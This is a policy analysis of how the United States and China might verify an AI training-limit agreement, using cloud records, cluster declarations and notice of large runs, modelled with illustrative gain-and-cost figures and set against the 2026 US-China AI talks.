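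China's response to an American chip in 2025 suggests how it would treat verification equipment. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip and hand over supporting documents. The agency noted that American lawmakers wanted advanced chips to report their location, and claimed that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied the allegation, and the agency published no proof of it. Location reporting is also one of the cheaper ways to verify declarations, but Beijing would have reason to refuse any such feature designed in California, even if it would help verify a treaty.

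Chinese officials say in general terms what they would want instead. On 28 September 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", with the United Nations as the main channel for global rules, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么* (2026), a commentary on the September talks, is more specific about reciprocity. It argues that the main disagreement is over who decides that an AI incident is a serious threat to national security, and whether one side alone can set the threshold for reporting it. A training limit would raise the same question about who defines a covered run and who decides that a log entry looks suspicious.

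Declarations would create a different problem for Beijing, because an honest one would have to include smuggled Nvidia chips. If it listed serial numbers, it would help American prosecutors trace the dealers who sold the chips and help the Commerce Department close the routes they used to evade export controls.

Cloud records could expose Beijing less than they first seem to. Tan describes INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train systems for finance and science. If each chip counts as 2.5 H100s, that cluster would need about 500 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. If providers had to report only customers with at least 16,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish a covered run in about six months, no provider would have to report INF Tech. The American export rule of November 2026 starts much lower, at about 750 H100s, because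 it is meant to restrict Chinese computing, not just measure it.

The next table applies the test to both governments, using the same V (10) and C (4) for each to isolate the effect of coverage. In reality, both values would differ between the governments.

| Agreement | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud records alone | q = 0.15, E = 1. Gain 1.5, cost 5 | q = 0.05, E = 2. Gain 0.5, cost 6 |
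| Checked declarations of all large clusters | q = 0.5, E = 1.5. Gain 5, cost 5.5 | q = 0.65, E = 3. Gain 6.5, cost 7 |

Under cloud records, both governments refuse by a wide margin. Under checked declarations, both come close to signing but fall short for different reasons. Washington's q is lower because Chinese sites leave fewer permits and company filings for outsiders to find, so an undeclared cluster is more likely to stay hidden there. Beijing's E is higher because of the smuggled chips and because it expects any inspection data to reach American intelligence. The sizes of these differences are guesses, but their directions seem fairly safe.

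### The countries in between

Much of the evidence about Chinese training abroad is in Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Singapore and Japan, and those governments would weigh for themselves whether to sign. Daley assumes a bilateral deal for simplicity, but says a real one would depend on other states that host chips and cloud services.

A host country gets little of V. If Malaysia helps to stop a dangerous training run, the whole world shares the benefit, while Malaysian data centres lose customers who don't want to be recorded. Tan expects the Southeast Asian data-centre market to exceed $30 billion by 2030 and says that American hyperscalers are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Tan argues that customer checks imposed by Washington would make these countries lose revenue and relationships, and would extend American authority over data centres on their soil.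 If the paperwork becomes too heavy, data centres might switch to Chinese chips, which would move the records out of Washington's reach. This is not an immediate danger, since China is short of AI chips to export.

Host countries already face similar unequal treatment. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the November rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian operator therefore faces a licence requirement that an American competitor in the same industrial park does not.

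An agreement signed by both Washington and Beijing would probably suit the host countries better than the present arrangement. Malaysia could then collect one set of records for both powers without taking a side. A locally owned operator's records would also be more credible than Oracle's, because neither rival controls the operator. Only these records could pass the strict test for both countries at once, and only if American developers also rented from such operators, which they have little reason to do. The hosts could reasonably ask for something in return, such as an assured supply of chips for operators that keep good records.

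### Reciprocal records and phased duties

The most obvious answer to Beijing's complaint is to have Chinese clouds report their large customers to the inspectorate, as American ones do. This would satisfy the demand for reciprocity and cover the Chinese developers that rent at home, such as MiniMax and Moonshot. It would not help Washington much, because Beijing could order Alibaba to alter its records. If reciprocal records raised Washington's q from 0.15 to 0.25, its gain would be 2.5 points against a loss of 5. The records would mainly serve as a second check on declarations, since a state that omitted a cluster would also have to keep the cluster's tenants out of the cloud company's accounts.

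The order in which duties begin also affects the result. Suppose the numbers in the first table describe a single year. If the limit starts at once with only cloud records to check it, a state loses two points in each year before checked declarations begin and gains half a point in each year after, so it needs four years to recover from one year of delay. If the states open their clusters first and start the limit later, a state loses only the 1.5 points from exposure in each year before the limit starts, and recovering from one such year takes three years. Opening first also lets each side test the other's declarations before it gives up any training of its own.

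If one state discloses its sites first, its rival could collect the list and then withdraw. Both sides could reduce that risk by exchanging information in matched steps, based on shares of total declared capacity. Each could disclose a tenth of its chips in the first month, another tenth in the second, and so on. This would be fairer than matching site for site. The United States probably has many more large sites, so China might finish its list while most American sites were still undisclosed.

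Some of the work could begin without a treaty. Daley points to the international Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing seismic monitoring methods before governments adopted them in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That pace would be far too slow for AI. He suggests short rounds of testing, perhaps starting with parallel national exercises. Laboratories, chip makers and cloud companies would find out what candidate systems can detect, what information they leak and how quickly they give warning. The tests would replace some of the guesses for q and E with measurements, though they would not change either government's interests.

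### Paying in chips, minerals and amnesty

If an agreement is worth more to one side, that side can offer the other something in return for signing. The usual suggestion is that Washington offer Beijing access to better chips. The two governments already bargain over technology restrictions. Under their trade truce, the Trump administration held off new technology curbs in exchange for a steady flow of critical minerals from China, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails 'great' ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*, but American officials complain that the minerals are arriving too slowly and in smaller amounts than they expected.

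Chip sales would be a weak incentive to sign at present. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip they can buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own supply. HeadTopics reports that Trump has floated selling China the better Blackwell line, but only after two or three years, when newer chips will be better still. A government that suspects back doors in the H20 will not put much value on a promise of more American hardware. Every extra 32,000 H100-equivalents in China would also be enough for another covered run in 90 days, although chips sold to a declared site with known serial numbers would be easy to count.

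Rented computing power looks more promising as an incentive to sign. Chinese companies wanted it enough to rush to reserve capacity abroad before the November rule. Washington could license large foreign rentals on condition that the operator, preferably one that is neither American nor Chinese, reports them to the inspectorate. Chinese companies would regain access to good chips, and the share of Chinese training that appears in independent records would rise instead of fall. This would reverse current policy. According to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so the Treasury, which leads the AI talks with Beijing, also helped push Chinese training towards clusters that no foreign record covers. Tan describes another objection, that Washington can use cloud restrictions as a threat only once. It has now used them, though it could still offer to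 relax them.

An amnesty for smuggled chips might do more than either. Washington would promise not to use a Chinese declaration to prosecute dealers or punish the companies that hold the chips, as long as the chips entered China before a fixed date. In the invented numbers, that might cut Beijing's E from 3 to 2, turning a half-point shortfall into a half-point surplus. Washington would also benefit, because an honest list would remove the largest uncertainty in the chip balance and so make hidden clusters easier to spot. If Washington's q rose from 0.5 to 0.6, its gain would be 6 against a cost of 5.5, and both governments would sign. But smugglers would go unpunished and might expect another amnesty later. The amnesty would also struggle to win support in Washington in the same season as the scandal over alleged smuggling that brought down Nvidia's chief executive.

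If the United States is reluctant to sign because it leads in AI, China could also offer it a reliable supply of magnets. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, Tan notes, and American defence companies need them.

### Notice of large runs, without a limit

Daley's proposal avoids most of C. Neither side would cap its training. Each would declare runs above an agreed size in advance and submit them to monitoring, and would be forbidden to conduct such runs without taking both steps. National laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that they could not secretly alter. A joint technical body would compare narrowly defined reports with chip inventories and request managed access where they did not match. Daley mentions closer inspection and the suspension of reciprocal market access as possible responses to a breach.

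A duty to give notice of training runs, like a duty to declare clusters, would cover in-house machines as well as rented ones. The gap in the evidence would remain, because undeclared runs would be no easier to find, but it would matter less. A state that misses a rival's secret run under a notice agreement loses only a warning, whereas under a limit it may have held back its own developers while the rival went ahead.

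Daley accepts the objection that a leader gains little from mutual warning. It mostly learns about runs that will not catch up with it, while its rival learns from its notices when to speed up. Suppose warning is worth 3 points to the state that is behind, with q = 0.6, C = 0.5 and E = 1. That state gains 1.8 and loses 1.5, so it signs. If warning is worth only 1.5 points to the leader, the leader gains 0.9, loses the same 1.5 and refuses. It would need to value warning at 2.5 or more to sign. Daley thinks mutual warning is plausible only if both sides expect to keep developing AI, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the possible cost of an emergency effort to catch up exceeds the benefit of concealment. If a lead in AI could be decisive, he sees no incentive for the leader to take part.

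The objection is strongest if Washington is confident of a large and durable lead. The evidence for such a lead is mixed. Huxiu cites Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points in a public ranking based on users' votes. With that gap, users would prefer the American model about 55% of the time. But the votes mostly reflect how much people like a model's answers, not how well it does research or writes attack code, and the comparison is months old. Bessent, however, thinks Chinese chipmaking is probably many years behind. If he is right, the American lead in computing power should last longer than the lead in chatbots.

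A leader may still want warning for reasons that have little to do with catching up. It cannot be sure that a secret state project is behind just because the rival's public models are. It may also worry that the rival will overestimate an American run and respond recklessly, which accurate notice would make less likely. These benefits seem real but modest. The objection probably defeats a standalone notice agreement, but it is much weaker if the leader also gets minerals, better information about Chinese clusters or some other concession.

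Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve discussions with China. He also calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Both could follow from the same calculation, since the leading country gives up little by talking but might give up a lot under a binding agreement.

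### Where the talks stand

China and the United States are discussing AI incidents and military use, not limits on training. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultation arrangement in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent the American one. A Huxiu article connects the timing to a CNN report two days earlier, which said an AI tool had led American military analysts to conclude wrongly that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. According to CNN, a senior analyst stopped a boarding operation at the last moment. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the dialogue to the incident.

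Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due by November. Stan notes that the White House's summary does not define an incident. Chip export controls stayed off the agenda, according to Huxiu, which cites the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Their absence matters for any training limit because the limit would count chips, and Beijing would most naturally ask for chips in return.

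Chinese suggestions for the November exchange also left verification out. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account affiliated with Chinese state television, proposed three subjects in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: common definitions and grades of AI risk, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for other countries. The rules would set deadlines and consequences for a side that failed to report, which does concern compliance. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin on 24 November, thought the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent similarly expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds a direct alert channel for serious incidents.

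Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on remote access took effect. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. It also reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule. The commerce ministry had warned of countermeasures. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the newspaper that the two sides must manage their differences over the chip measures to stop relations getting worse.

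The next day, Bessent described the most concrete result, saying the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human decision. VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. This promise would be far harder to verify than a training limit because it concerns a decision inside a military command, with no building to photograph or chips to count.

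The leaders' meeting was separate from the AI dialogue, which the two governments scheduled for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Public accounts do not make clear what the dialogue produced. No published agenda for it, and no official account of the September and Shenzhen meetings, mentions the verification of training, cloud records or declarations of clusters. Officials may have raised these subjects privately, but neither side's public aims went that far. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
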